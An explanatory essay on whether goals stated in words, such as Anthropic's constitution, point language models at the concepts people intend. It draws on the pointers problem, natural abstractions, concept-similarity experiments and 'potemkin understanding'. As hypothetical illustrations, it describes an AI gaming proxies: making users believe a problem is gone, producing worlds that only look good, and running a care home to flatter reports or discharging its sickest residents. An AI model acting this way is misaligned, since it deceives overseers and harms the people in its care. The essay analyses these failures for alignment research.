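# Whether goals stated in words point language models at what people mean

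## The claim that a goal can be given to an AI in words

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the aims people have for them. Early writers in the field mostly pictured a machine that would need those aims stated formally, such as in a rule for scoring outcomes, and they expected the rule to be extremely hard to write. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting human writing, can discuss words such as "health", "harm" or "flourishing" fluently and in detail. Developers now steer these models largely with *goal statements*, sentences in ordinary language that say what an AI system should bring about or how it should behave. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with the help of *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A *constitution* here is a document of principles that a developer uses to train a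 model's behaviour.

Some researchers conclude that people can now use plain language to give an AI a goal, a task that once looked hard, because the model has already learned what the words mean. Whether they are right depends on what the difficulty was.

### A wish and what it leaves out

The standard illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A person in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their elderly mother inside. The person has an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. After events have run their course, the device resets time with a probability that depends on the outcome, and it repeats this until an outcome is not reset. If it resets 99 per cent of the time after heads and 1 per cent of the time after tails, a fair coin will end up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, the chance that an outcome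 is final is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by its chance of not being reset. Whoever sets the reset probabilities can therefore favour particular futures, including some very unlikely ones.

The Outcome Pump takes no instructions in English, but it has a scanner and some pattern matching. The owner holds up a photograph of the mother, has the device identify her whole body from it, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device also has a regret button and is set to avoid any future in which the owner presses it, but a falling beam kills the owner before they can press it. If the owner had thought to rule out explosions, the mother might have dropped from a window and broken her neck.

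The story involves no malice. The device gives weight only to distance, while the owner wanted her alive, unburned, not terrified, and still in touch with the people she knows. The owner would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. A human rescuer doesn't need to be told any of this, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that such a morality has a finite description but thinks it is a long one, and he compares patching the wish one exclusion at a time to writing out a table of one's judgments on every possible course of events.

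He does allow for a genie to whom it is safe to make a wish. It would have to share all of the wisher's criteria of judgment, and then a very short sentence would do: "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." So the story never ruled out brief instructions. It made their success depend on what the listener already has. In a preface of May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who had taken the story for a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. His subject, he wrote, was the complexity of what a superintelligence has to *want*. (He and the researcher Matthew Barnett have argued at length over how much the success of language models bears on that.)

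### Values as variables in a world model

Suppose the owner had instead tried to aim the device at the mother being safe and well. No scanner can detect that. People work it out from what they see and hear, as they do with almost everything they care about.

A *world model* is a system's internal representation of how things are and how they work. A *latent variable* is a quantity in a world model that the system infers rather than observes directly, such as another person's happiness. Strictly speaking, trees and cars are latent variables too, because the brain infers them from the light that reaches the eye.

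*The Pointers Problem* (2020), by John Wentworth, starts from this fact. Wentworth models a human as an ideal reasoner whose world model is a causal diagram of variables X. The reasoner chooses the action A that maximises expected utility, E[u(X) | do(A)], where u scores states of the world and do(A) means that the reasoner makes A happen. Most of the variables that u depends on are latent, and people care about the true values of these variables, rather than their own estimates. For example, someone can hope that a person missing for ten years is living happily somewhere, even though they may never find out. People also care about strangers they will never think of. The model allows for this because the reasoner only has to compute the parts of u that its actions change.

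To help such a person, an AI must therefore optimise something whose inputs are first defined inside the person's own world model. The *pointers problem* is to work out which functions of which variables in the environment, or in some other world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to define "correspond" concretely enough to build an objective on it. A *pointer* here is anything that singles out one item in a world model or in the world so that a goal can be about it.

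Some concepts do seem to correspond to something in the world. "Tree" tracks a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about one tree by examining another. Even an alien with a radically different world model would have reason to notice this pattern. The hypothesis of *natural abstractions* is that some summaries are so useful for prediction that very different learners should arrive at them. But a person may sincerely want ghosts to actually be happy, even though nothing in the world corresponds to "ghost". The same is true of "perpetual motion machine". It is much less clear where "dignity" or "a good life" falls between trees and ghosts.

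The obvious workarounds do little to solve the problem. An AI could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking, but it would then learn to produce worlds that look good in pictures (in Wentworth's example, ones where genocide stays out of the news). It could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those, but people cannot foresee most of the consequences. Some actions may not fit their concepts at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted those of a premodern thinker. The AI could also watch how people behave, but their choices reflect only their estimates of the world, and it could not learn from those choices how much people value the happiness of those they never affect. Wentworth sees a dilemma behind these failures: an AI that reasons with the human world model inherits its errors and predicts badly, but a better model may not define the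 variables on which human values depend.

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates several difficulties involved here. The dilemma is a case of what he calls ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a world model treats as existing. His example is depression, which people speak of as a single hidden condition behind a person's symptoms, while many psychologists regard it as a group of phenomena that reinforce one another. Using a single hidden variable may just make prediction easier, or it may commit people to an extra fact about the world. People adopt such variables for convenience and then come to care about them. An AI that tracked every symptom but had no variable for depression would have more information than its users, yet nothing in its model would correspond to what they had asked it to eliminate. The worst solution would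 be for the AI to aim at making them believe that depression was gone.

Demski also revises the ghost example, which looks harmless as it stands because if there are no ghosts, no ghost is unhappy. He imagines people who are honest, work hard and refuse to murder their relatives because they want to please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they found out that there are no ghosts, they might keep the morals and drop the explanation, drop both, or try to separate the values they would have held anyway from those that the belief had warped. They would not trust their own first reaction, so an AI that correctly predicted that reaction and acted on it would not yet be giving them what they wanted.

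Two other problems on his list directly concern goals in words. The first is identifiability, which arises because human behaviour is consistent with too many different sets of values. Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations does not help, because a learner can easily arrive at the right values with the sign reversed. Yet people read each other's wishes correctly quite often, so they must be using prior knowledge that a machine would need too. The second is the problem of the compressed pointer, which is how a small amount of information could direct a machine to human values when nobody can give it the whole of them.

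### A small pointer to a large object

Stating a goal to a language model in words is a proposed solution to the compressed pointer problem. The model is trained on what people write about their wishes, quarrels, illnesses and regrets. If that training has given it the prior knowledge people use to understand one another, a sentence may be enough to specify the goal.

Roger Dearnaley makes the boldest form of the claim in *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky that a safe AI must understand at least an entire human morality, which he estimates at roughly a gigabyte, made up of a genetic part and a cultural part that would fit into about a thousand books. He argues that a language model trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) has already absorbed all this, in many cultural versions and with its subtleties intact, so people only need to write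 a "verbal pointer" to the right elements of the model's world model. He counts 22,000 words in Anthropic's constitution. At six characters a word, that is about 130 kilobytes, several thousand times smaller than the morality it is supposed to point to.

He thinks much shorter pointers work surprisingly well. Anthropic's early experiments included an instruction to choose the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible". The phrase points to the model's concepts of harmlessness, ethics and possibility, and everything the model has learned about them fills in what the phrase leaves out. On this account, a request to get someone's mother out of a burning building doesn't need to mention the gas main if the model already knows why people want their mothers rescued.

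Dearnaley sees complications. A world model built from the internet contains contradictions, since fiction and factual writing conflict over whether vampires exist, and religion and science conflict over much else. If the words of a goal refer to a contested idea, the system takes on the disagreement too. He also limits the claim to *outer alignment*, which means specifying the right goal, not getting a system to hold it.

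Mark Pock, Andre Ye and Jared Moore made an academic version of the claim three years earlier in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023), where they argue from a theory of meaning. They describe fairness and liberty as social objects, which consist of the relations a society has built up around them over its history, and say that people treat language as the main authority on what these objects are. A child learns what "fair" means by picking up the norms about effort and reward associated with the word. In their view, a network that models the whole body of human text picks up the same relations, and lacking a body is not much of a handicap because what it has to learn is largely made of language. They conclude that even a model with no training in good behaviour already grasps morality "in concept", and that a constitution for it "could take any form".

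Pock and colleagues caution that the model's grasp of human values is only as good as its text is representative, and cultures with strong oral traditions leave little trace in that text. They also deny that a value such as fairness has a single meaning. They see this as a point in favour of the model before further training, which retains the whole range of human views, and against attempts to narrow that range. The lack of a single meaning is awkward for anyone who hopes to point a model at *the* concept of fairness.

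Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) reaches a similar position by contrasting two ways to give an AI a goal. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for good behaviour and hope that it acquires the right goal. Herd would first let the system learn about the world, by any method, and then choose its goal from the concepts it has learned. He compares the task to conveying "kindness" to an alien. Without a common language, we can only show it examples of people helping each other, and it might learn a related but importantly different concept, such as condescending charity. If the alien knows some of our language, we can use the word "kindness" and many others to narrow down the meaning. Herd concedes that its concept and ours might still differ.

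Developers can use a goal stated in words in two ways. They can store it as text that a language model reads when a program calls on the model repeatedly to plan and act. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe such systems in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), and hold that they behave as though they had beliefs and desires, so that everyday psychology predicts what they will do. Developers can also use the text during training to shape what the model becomes. Anthropic does this with its constitution, which relies openly on shared meaning. Where the constitution uses an ethical term without defining it, Anthropic intends the term to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context".

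*What Even Is This Timeline* (2026), by a worried critic of Claude's constitution, gives perhaps the clearest account of why giving an AI a goal in words might work. Learning to predict the internet required a great deal of implicit knowledge about people, language and morality. When a story has established a character as cheerful and kind, a good predictor will not continue it with that character wishing someone dead. The constitution establishes a character called Claude, and the hope is that plans to harm humanity will be improbable continuations in the same way. The critic finds it terrifying that so much rests on statistical inference from text, and is unsure whether this kind of alignment is relevant to the kind that matters in the long run.

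### The argument in five premises

These writers' claims can be combined into one argument, though none of them states it in this form and some would not defend all of it.

1. *Sharing*: the model has the human concept that the words of the goal statement express.
2. *Reference*: the model's words and concepts are about things in the world, and not only about other words.
3. *Extension*: the model's concept covers the right cases, including cases unlike any it learned from.
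4. *Selection*: the words of the goal statement pick out that concept and not a close rival.
5. *Adoption*: the system pursues what the words pick out.

If all five hold, the goal statement is a *working pointer*, meaning it leads the system to act on the intended thing in both new and familiar cases. It does not work if even one of them fails. Suppose, for example, that the manager of a care home puts an AI system in charge of the staff rota, kitchen orders, medicine rounds and care records, and tells it to "Keep the residents of this care home well".

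A *concept* is whatever in a mind or model lets it decide which cases a word applies to and draw inferences from that. To share people's concept of being well, the system must recognize that a resident who is in pain, lonely or suffering from an untreated infection is not well. It must also draw ordinary inferences, for instance that a resident who has stopped coming to meals may need a visit. If the system had learned only that "well" goes with normal blood pressure, more careful wording would not help, because the model would have no better concept for the words to pick out. The residents might then end up miserable even though their blood pressure was normal.

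Reference requires a connection between all this and the actual residents. It is possible to know how a word relates to other words, including its definitions and implications (*inferential understanding*), without connecting it to the things it is about (*referential understanding*). A system might write a faultless page on dehydration in old age even though nothing in its workings connected "dehydrated" to the woman in room 12. Its goal would then be about entries in the care records, or about nothing in particular. The fault could also lie with the manager. If part of what the manager means by "well" doesn't correspond to anything real, no system can achieve it.

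The manager and the system might agree about every resident for years and still disagree about an *edge case*, a case unlike those from which they learned the concept. A new drug might remove all of a resident's distress but also most of her curiosity. A woman with dementia might be calmest when the staff play along with her belief that her dead husband will be home for supper. Extension requires the system's concept to give the right verdict in these cases too. This is harder for capable systems, because they search among arrangements that nobody has tried. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) grants that models act on a nuanced understanding of human values, but doubts that their concepts match ours closely enough to be "robust to optimization". A system's agreement with us about the world as it is gives little assurance that we would agree with what it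 found if it searched hard for improvements by its own standards.

A model that has the right concept of being well also has many similar ones, such as being medically stable, being cheerful, telling the nurse that one feels fine, and satisfying the inspectors. Any of these could serve as a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the manager wants but can differ from it. Selection requires that the manager's eight words pick out the intended concept. "The residents of this care home" is also ambiguous. It might mean the people who live there today, or whoever lives there at a given time, and on the second reading the system could improve its results by moving the sickest residents out. A human deputy would hardly notice the ambiguity, but the system has to reach the same interpretation from the words and whatever it knows of the circumstances.

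Even if all of that is true, a system that can answer any question about what the manager meant, down to the woman in room 12, may still run the home to improve the figures in the monthly report, because its training rewarded good reports. Adoption requires the system to act on the meaning it has worked out. In Yudkowsky's preface, the old argument is mainly about what a machine wants, as against what it can predict. Dearnaley doesn't claim that understanding guarantees adoption either. He says the hard part is creating an environment that successfully trains the behaviour he describes. Even if his verbal pointer identifies exactly the goal he intends for the care home's system, the system may not adopt it.

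## Whether language models form the same concepts as people

A theoretical argument and a set of experiments bear on the first premise, that language models share people's concepts. The argument is that capable learners will tend to form the same concepts as people, and the experiments compare the concepts of language models and people directly. The argument is stronger for concepts like "tree" than for values, and the experimental results follow much the same pattern.

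### Why different learners might arrive at the same concepts

John Wentworth, who formulated the pointers problem, set out the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they will do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains those values, just as their bodies do. But nobody could use the model to give a machine those values as a goal, because no variable in it stands for them. Someone would first have to specify which enormously complicated function of molecule positions represents what these people care about. Wentworth calls this function the *embedding* of values in the model. He argues that any model that predicts people well enough has their values in it somewhere, and that the hard part is finding them.

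A molecule-level simulation of a forest includes every fact about trees but has no simple variable for "tree". Yet when researchers look inside neural networks that learn only to predict, they find one: a single neuron, or a fixed combination of a few neurons, that responds to trees. This happens with a variety of network designs and datasets, so it can't be a quirk of one design. Wentworth infers that "tree" must be an easy concept to arrive at.

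In his explanation, the concept keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk has effects, but the random motion of the air swamps them before they reach someone across the field. What someone can learn from one oak about other oaks far away is not lost this way. A simulation with unlimited memory could carry every detail and wouldn't need a summary. Real networks and brains have limited capacity, and they save much of it by passing on only the summary. This could lead very different learners to settle on the same summaries, as the hypothesis of natural abstractions predicts.

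The clearest example is a box of gas, which Wentworth describes in *The Plan* (2025). Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts even slightly unsure soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The best remaining predictions depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on these quantities, because the physics of the gas limits what any observer can predict.

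Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. Two agents make the same predictions about some observations, which divide into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, such as the state of the gas at different times. Each agent explains the observations with its own latent variables, which may look nothing like the other's. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, the parts carry no further information about one another, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
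- *Redundancy*: an observer can work out Λ from many different parts, as one can read off the energy of the gas at any moment.

If one agent has such a variable, it must be a function of the latent variables that the other agent uses to explain the same observations, so a translation between the two agents exists. Wentworth acknowledges in *The Plan* that the theory explains more about which information a learner should keep than about how the learner will represent it. How structure in the environment ends up inside a trained network is still largely an open question.

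Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though they are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is a jumble of evolutionary accidents too, he says, but "tree" is still a good concept. So is "human", because learning about one person tells you a lot about people elsewhere. Values would be one component of the concept "human", much as a branching pattern is a component of "tree". In 2020 he gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He gave only about a 10 per cent chance that an AI would become aligned by this route, mostly because he doubted that further training would make a system pursue the values it had represented.

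Wentworth later narrowed the claim, explaining that his 70 per cent had been about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and that he would now put it at 85 per cent or more. He was less certain that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values vary so much between cultures. People can disagree, for example, about why liberty matters and how much of it to give up for safety, but they need a common concept of liberty to have the argument. Similarly, the care home's system might have good concepts of pain, companionship and the freedom to refuse a bath without having a concept of how the manager balances them, and interpreting "well" in the manager's instruction requires some such balance.

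The gas example also works because the reason for the concept lies outside the observer, which may not be true of everything people value. One reader of *The Plan* objected that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural only for minds built like ours. *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions Yudkowsky's related worry that an AI might share no *reflective* concepts with people, meaning concepts whose boundaries depend on the workings of whoever uses them. "Easy to understand" is one, since how easy something is depends on who has to understand it.

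Language models can also acquire such concepts by learning human language. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) raises the possibility that anything that successfully learns a human language also acquires the concepts the language expresses, and treats this as partly right. A variable that tracks what people find funny would help a model predict what they write about jokes, even if no alien would ever need one. A language model is therefore more likely to share our concepts than the generic learner in Wentworth's argument. But the model's variable may track how people talk about humour, and only roughly what they find funny.

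Researchers have mostly worked the theory through on easy cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts* complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely discuss anything like "friendship" or "goodness", although much of the debate about alignment concerns concepts of that kind. It proposes a standard list on which to try out each new piece of theory, as programmers run a fixed set of tests on their software. The list runs from balls, oranges and a volume of ideal gas, through dogs and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness. (There was an earlier proposal in this spirit: Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, derived tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts and found that networks passed several of them on a simple visual task.)

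Readers of the proposal suggested some harder cases. Rocking chairs, office chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, except that one person can sit on each of them. "Honesty" is harder still. Someone who puts down poisoned bait deceives the ants that carry it home, but we wouldn't normally call this dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as beings we communicate with. The reader who raised this case wondered why a superintelligent system would think about humans any differently.

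### Comparing concepts by their similarities

Researchers can't directly compare a person's concept with a model's, because no part of a brain corresponds in any obvious way to a particular part of a network. Instead, they measure how similar the concepts in a set are to one another for people, do the same for a model, and compare the two patterns of similarity.

Take four words that matter in a care home: comfort, calm, loneliness and fever. They form six pairs. Suppose that people and a model rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

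| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| comfort, calm | 9 | 8 |
| comfort, loneliness | 2 | 3 |
| comfort, fever | 1 | 1 |
| calm, loneliness | 3 | 4 |
| calm, fever | 2 | 2 |
| loneliness, fever | 4 | 3 |

The usual way to compare two such lists is the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Both lists have an average of 3.5. Multiplying each pair's deviations from the average and adding the products gives 33.5. The squared deviations add to 41.5 for people and 29.5 for the model, so r = 33.5 / √(41.5 × 29.5), or about 0.96. The model places loneliness a little closer to comfort and a little further from fever than people do, but the layout is nearly the same.

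The scores can come from a model's answers to questions or from its internal activity while it processes the words. The choice matters because a model may represent a concept and still answer questions about it badly.

### What the comparisons have found

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to study which features of a model and its training go with human-like concepts. Their human data came from an existing collection of 4.7 million judgments, in which 12,340 people on the internet had picked the odd one out of three objects. They chose 128 of these objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and put about 35,000 questions to each of 77 open models, asking which of two objects was more similar to a third.

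They used the answers to arrange the objects as points in a 30-dimensional space, with similar objects close together. They then moved, rotated and scaled each model's arrangement to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score is the share of the variation in the human arrangement that the model's arrangement accounts for.

The best predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Larger models did better (r = 0.45 between the number of parameters and the score), as did models trained on more text (r = 0.33). Models trained on images as well as text did no better, and scored slightly worse once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Results were broadly similar with 213 words for emotions. These findings are correlational, as the researchers point out, because they compared existing models and did not train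 any for the study. GPT-5.4, a very capable OpenAI model, matched people less closely than some of the much weaker open models did, which is a reason not to treat general ability as a measure of shared concepts.

Brain scans allow a comparison between models and people that doesn't depend on anyone's answers. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, such as "seafood", "table" and "emotion". The participants saw each concept in a sentence, beside a picture and in a cloud of related words. The researchers calculated how consistently each small region of the brain responded to the same concept across the three formats. They also tested how well the internal activity of 15 models predicted each region's responses.

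The more consistently a brain region responded to concepts, the better the models predicted its responses. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the correlation between consistency and predictability was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, where the models also did well at predicting some visual areas that respond to images and not necessarily to concepts. These correlations show where in the brain the similarity to the models is greatest, not how great it is. The most interesting region lies low in the brain, near areas for high-level vision. Its predictability rose with its consistency (r of about 0.33) but was almost unrelated to how strongly it responded to language (about 0.01). This suggests that the models picked up more than the surface of sentences.

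Ryskina and colleagues also compared patterns of similarity directly, by correlating the distances between concepts in a model with the distances between the same concepts in the brain. All the models did better than chance. Unlike Studdiford and colleagues, they saw no clear effect of model size or instruction tuning.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Linear Concepts* that most of a model's concepts form during pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, and that later training modifies them only moderately. They followed one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through the three further stages of training that produced the Tulu 3 models. They grouped pieces of text by the internal activity they caused and treated each group as a concept. For every pair of pieces, they measured how far the two belonged together in each version of the model. The similarity score between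 two versions is 1 minus the average difference in these measurements. Scores stayed above 0.8, apart from a sharp drop at the last layer, and were higher than is typical between different models. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.

If so, instruction tuning may mostly improve the way a model uses concepts it already has. A model without this tuning may not respond sensibly to a question about lions and banjos, and a map drawn from its answers would then make its concepts look worse than they are. But Tulu 3 is a single case, and many of the groups are not concepts in the ordinary sense. In a closely related Llama model, 45 per cent of them were purely grammatical. A stable group for equality signs doesn't show that a concept of kindness is equally stable.

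Specht and colleagues also compared models from different developers. Qwen models of different sizes matched each other closely, while Qwen and Llama models matched only weakly, though their layers followed a roughly similar sequence. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that, for some concepts, models of one family applied the concept when given only its name, while models of another family still needed the definition. How often the name occurred in the training data did not explain which concepts these were. These differences between families fit poorly with the strongest version of the natural-abstraction hypothesis, which holds that separately trained models should converge. The same goal statement might therefore be a better pointer for one model than for another.

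### Concrete and abstract words

The words that matter most in goal statements are abstract, and the evidence that language models share people's concepts is weaker for such words. Even among their 128 objects, Studdiford and colleagues found a closer match for concepts that people rate as more concrete or more typical of their category, and a poorer match for words with several meanings.

Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, looked for this difference in the brain. Seven people listened to stories in a scanner, and the researchers predicted their brain activity from a language model, LLaMA2-7B, and separately from scores for 65 aspects of meaning. They calculated how much of the activity both could explain. The overlap was greater for the ten most concrete aspects, such as "face", "body" and "taste", than for the ten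 most abstract. The abstract ones included "pleasant", "unpleasant", "benefit" and "needs", which are close to what the manager of a care home has in mind. However, the abstract aspects did not explain significantly more of the activity that the model left unexplained. They may be worse predictors of brain activity, in which case the result wouldn't show that the model lacks them.

*Grounded Concreteness* (2026) summarises an old explanation from psychology for why the two kinds of word might differ. Concrete words have rich links to the senses, whereas people rely more on context to understand abstract words. Everyone who learns "lemon" has met much the same sour yellow fruit, but people learn "dignity" from very different situations. A language model might still do *better* with abstract words than with concrete ones if Pock and colleagues are right that text supplies most of what there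 is to learn about abstract words. Whether they are right depends partly on what people draw on when they think of such words.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this by repeating two psychological experiments on 21 models. In the original experiments, people saw an abstract word and listed the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. The first experiment sorted the responses into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal association. For each category, the researchers calculated the correlation, across words, between its share of a model's responses and its share of people's responses.

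In the first experiment, with 293 nouns, the best model reached an average correlation of 0.37 with people, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. In the second, with 236 words and a different set of categories, the best models reached about 0.33, compared with about 0.91 between people. In the first experiment, the models produced more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did not do reliably better. The 21 models included leading systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the gap is not confined to small or old models.

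The gap between 0.97 and 0.91 is hard to interpret, partly because both figures compare group averages, which smooth out personal quirks. A single person would presumably match the average less well. More importantly, the task measures only first responses, which may leave out much of what a model has learned. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, emotion, morality and social content. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and on this task, larger models did do better. In two of Google's Gemma models, they also found internal features that correlated with human ratings on most of these dimensions, at about 0.6 to 0.8.

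So a model can report, when asked, that a word has to do with feelings, even if it wouldn't have mentioned feelings unprompted. (Applying the word to a new case is a separate ability.) This gives the sharing premise more support than the figure of 0.33 suggests, but the gap could still matter for short goal statements, which leave the system to fill in nearly everything. Given "well", a person may think first of being warm, free of pain and among friends, while a model starts from "healthy", "fit" and "wellness". The manager could reduce the risk by asking about loneliness and fear explicitly, but the instruction would be longer and the manager would have to know in advance what to ask about.

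### Averages and boundaries

A model can get a nearly perfect overall score and still differ completely from people on one concept. A set of 128 concepts forms 8,128 pairs, and each concept occurs in only 127 of them. Suppose a model matched people exactly on everything except "well-being", and its similarities for that concept were random numbers with the usual average and spread. The overall correlation would still be about 0.98. The choice of measure can also hide differences. When Specht and colleagues compared the layers of a Qwen model using a standard measure of overall similarity, they saw two large blocks and almost none of the finer structure that other measures revealed.

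These experiments are also limited because they only compare concepts with each other. A concept's boundary depends on which cases fall under it, including cases that nobody would think of when rating "comfort" against "calm". Typical examples dominate such ratings, so they reveal little about edge cases. For example, a resident might be calm only because the staff have sedated her. A system that counted her as comfortable and a system that didn't could both produce exactly the scores in the table above.

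## Explaining a word and applying it

Researchers can look for a concept's boundary more directly by asking a model to apply the word. The care home's system might define "comfortable" as well as any nurse and still count the sedated resident as comfortable. Exams for people largely rely on the assumption that a student who explains a concept correctly and answers a few questions about it also understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this assumption works for people and might fail for models.

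### Why a short exam works for people

They treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting objects. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules sort poems, whereas Lincoln's year of birth is just a fact. Let X be all strings of text relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct.

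Suppose X contains only three strings: the definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables", a poem that fits it, and a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. There are 2³ = 8 possible interpretations. The correct one gives the values (1, 1, 0). Someone who thinks the middle line has 8 syllables gives (0, 0, 1), and every haiku they write will be wrong in the same way. If people only hold these two interpretations, we can tell which one someone holds by asking a single question about the definition.

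Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every string in S must equal f\*. Short exams work because F_h is small and human mistakes follow patterns.

Language models may have a different set of possible interpretations, F_l. A model with the values (1, 0, 1) would accept the right definition and get both poems wrong, which no person in the example does. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham façades of Potemkin villages. The model agrees with f\* on a keystone set, but its interpretation is not f\*, and each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. An exam designed for people is a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. (Strictly, it is enough if models have no misunderstandings that people lack.)

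In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but produced words that didn't rhyme when it tried to write in that scheme. The explanation is a keystone string that the model got right. The poem is a potemkin because it is a string with f\*(x) = 0 that the model treated as valid by offering it. But when the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, GPT-4o correctly answered that they didn't. It had now given the same string both values, which no function can do. The model seems to have had the ordinary concept of rhyme, not a strange one, and failed to use it while writing.

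### How often models misapply what they can define

The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and analogy; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Where a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three further tasks:

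- *Classify*: decide whether an example is a true instance. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and 40 Reddit posts that experts had checked for biases.
- *Generate*: produce an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an example about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity".
- *Edit*: change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a part missing.

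These are the percentages of wrong answers after a correct definition:

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The published figures for classification are twice the raw failure rates, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing would score 1. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on LessWrong complains that this inflates the numbers, and halves the figures for classification, generation and editing. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification figures, so models did fail 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks.

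Some of these failures probably have little to do with the concepts. Gemini-2.0 failed every generation task in game theory. One task was to write a game with nine outcomes, an exact number of which had to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A person could understand that idea and still get the payoff table wrong. For the psychological biases, Claude-3.5 made no mistakes when it wrote its own examples, but it disagreed with the experts on 31 per cent of the Reddit posts it judged. Whether an anxious post shows "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion, and the label came from a majority vote among three psychologists.

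The critic's better objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and apply words they can't define. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test any people, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 28 or 40 per cent is peculiar to models. The critic guesses that people would do better. The researchers did consider that a definition alone may be too weak a test, but adding correctly classified examples to the keystone set raised the models' later performance only modestly. However, a model counted as understanding a concept only if it got ten further questions right, and someone who is right 95 per cent of the time gets ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time.

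### Which failures persist in newer models

A model that misapplies a word might have a coherent but wrong concept, or it might not apply any one concept consistently. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept and then judge them in a separate query. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but under 2 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

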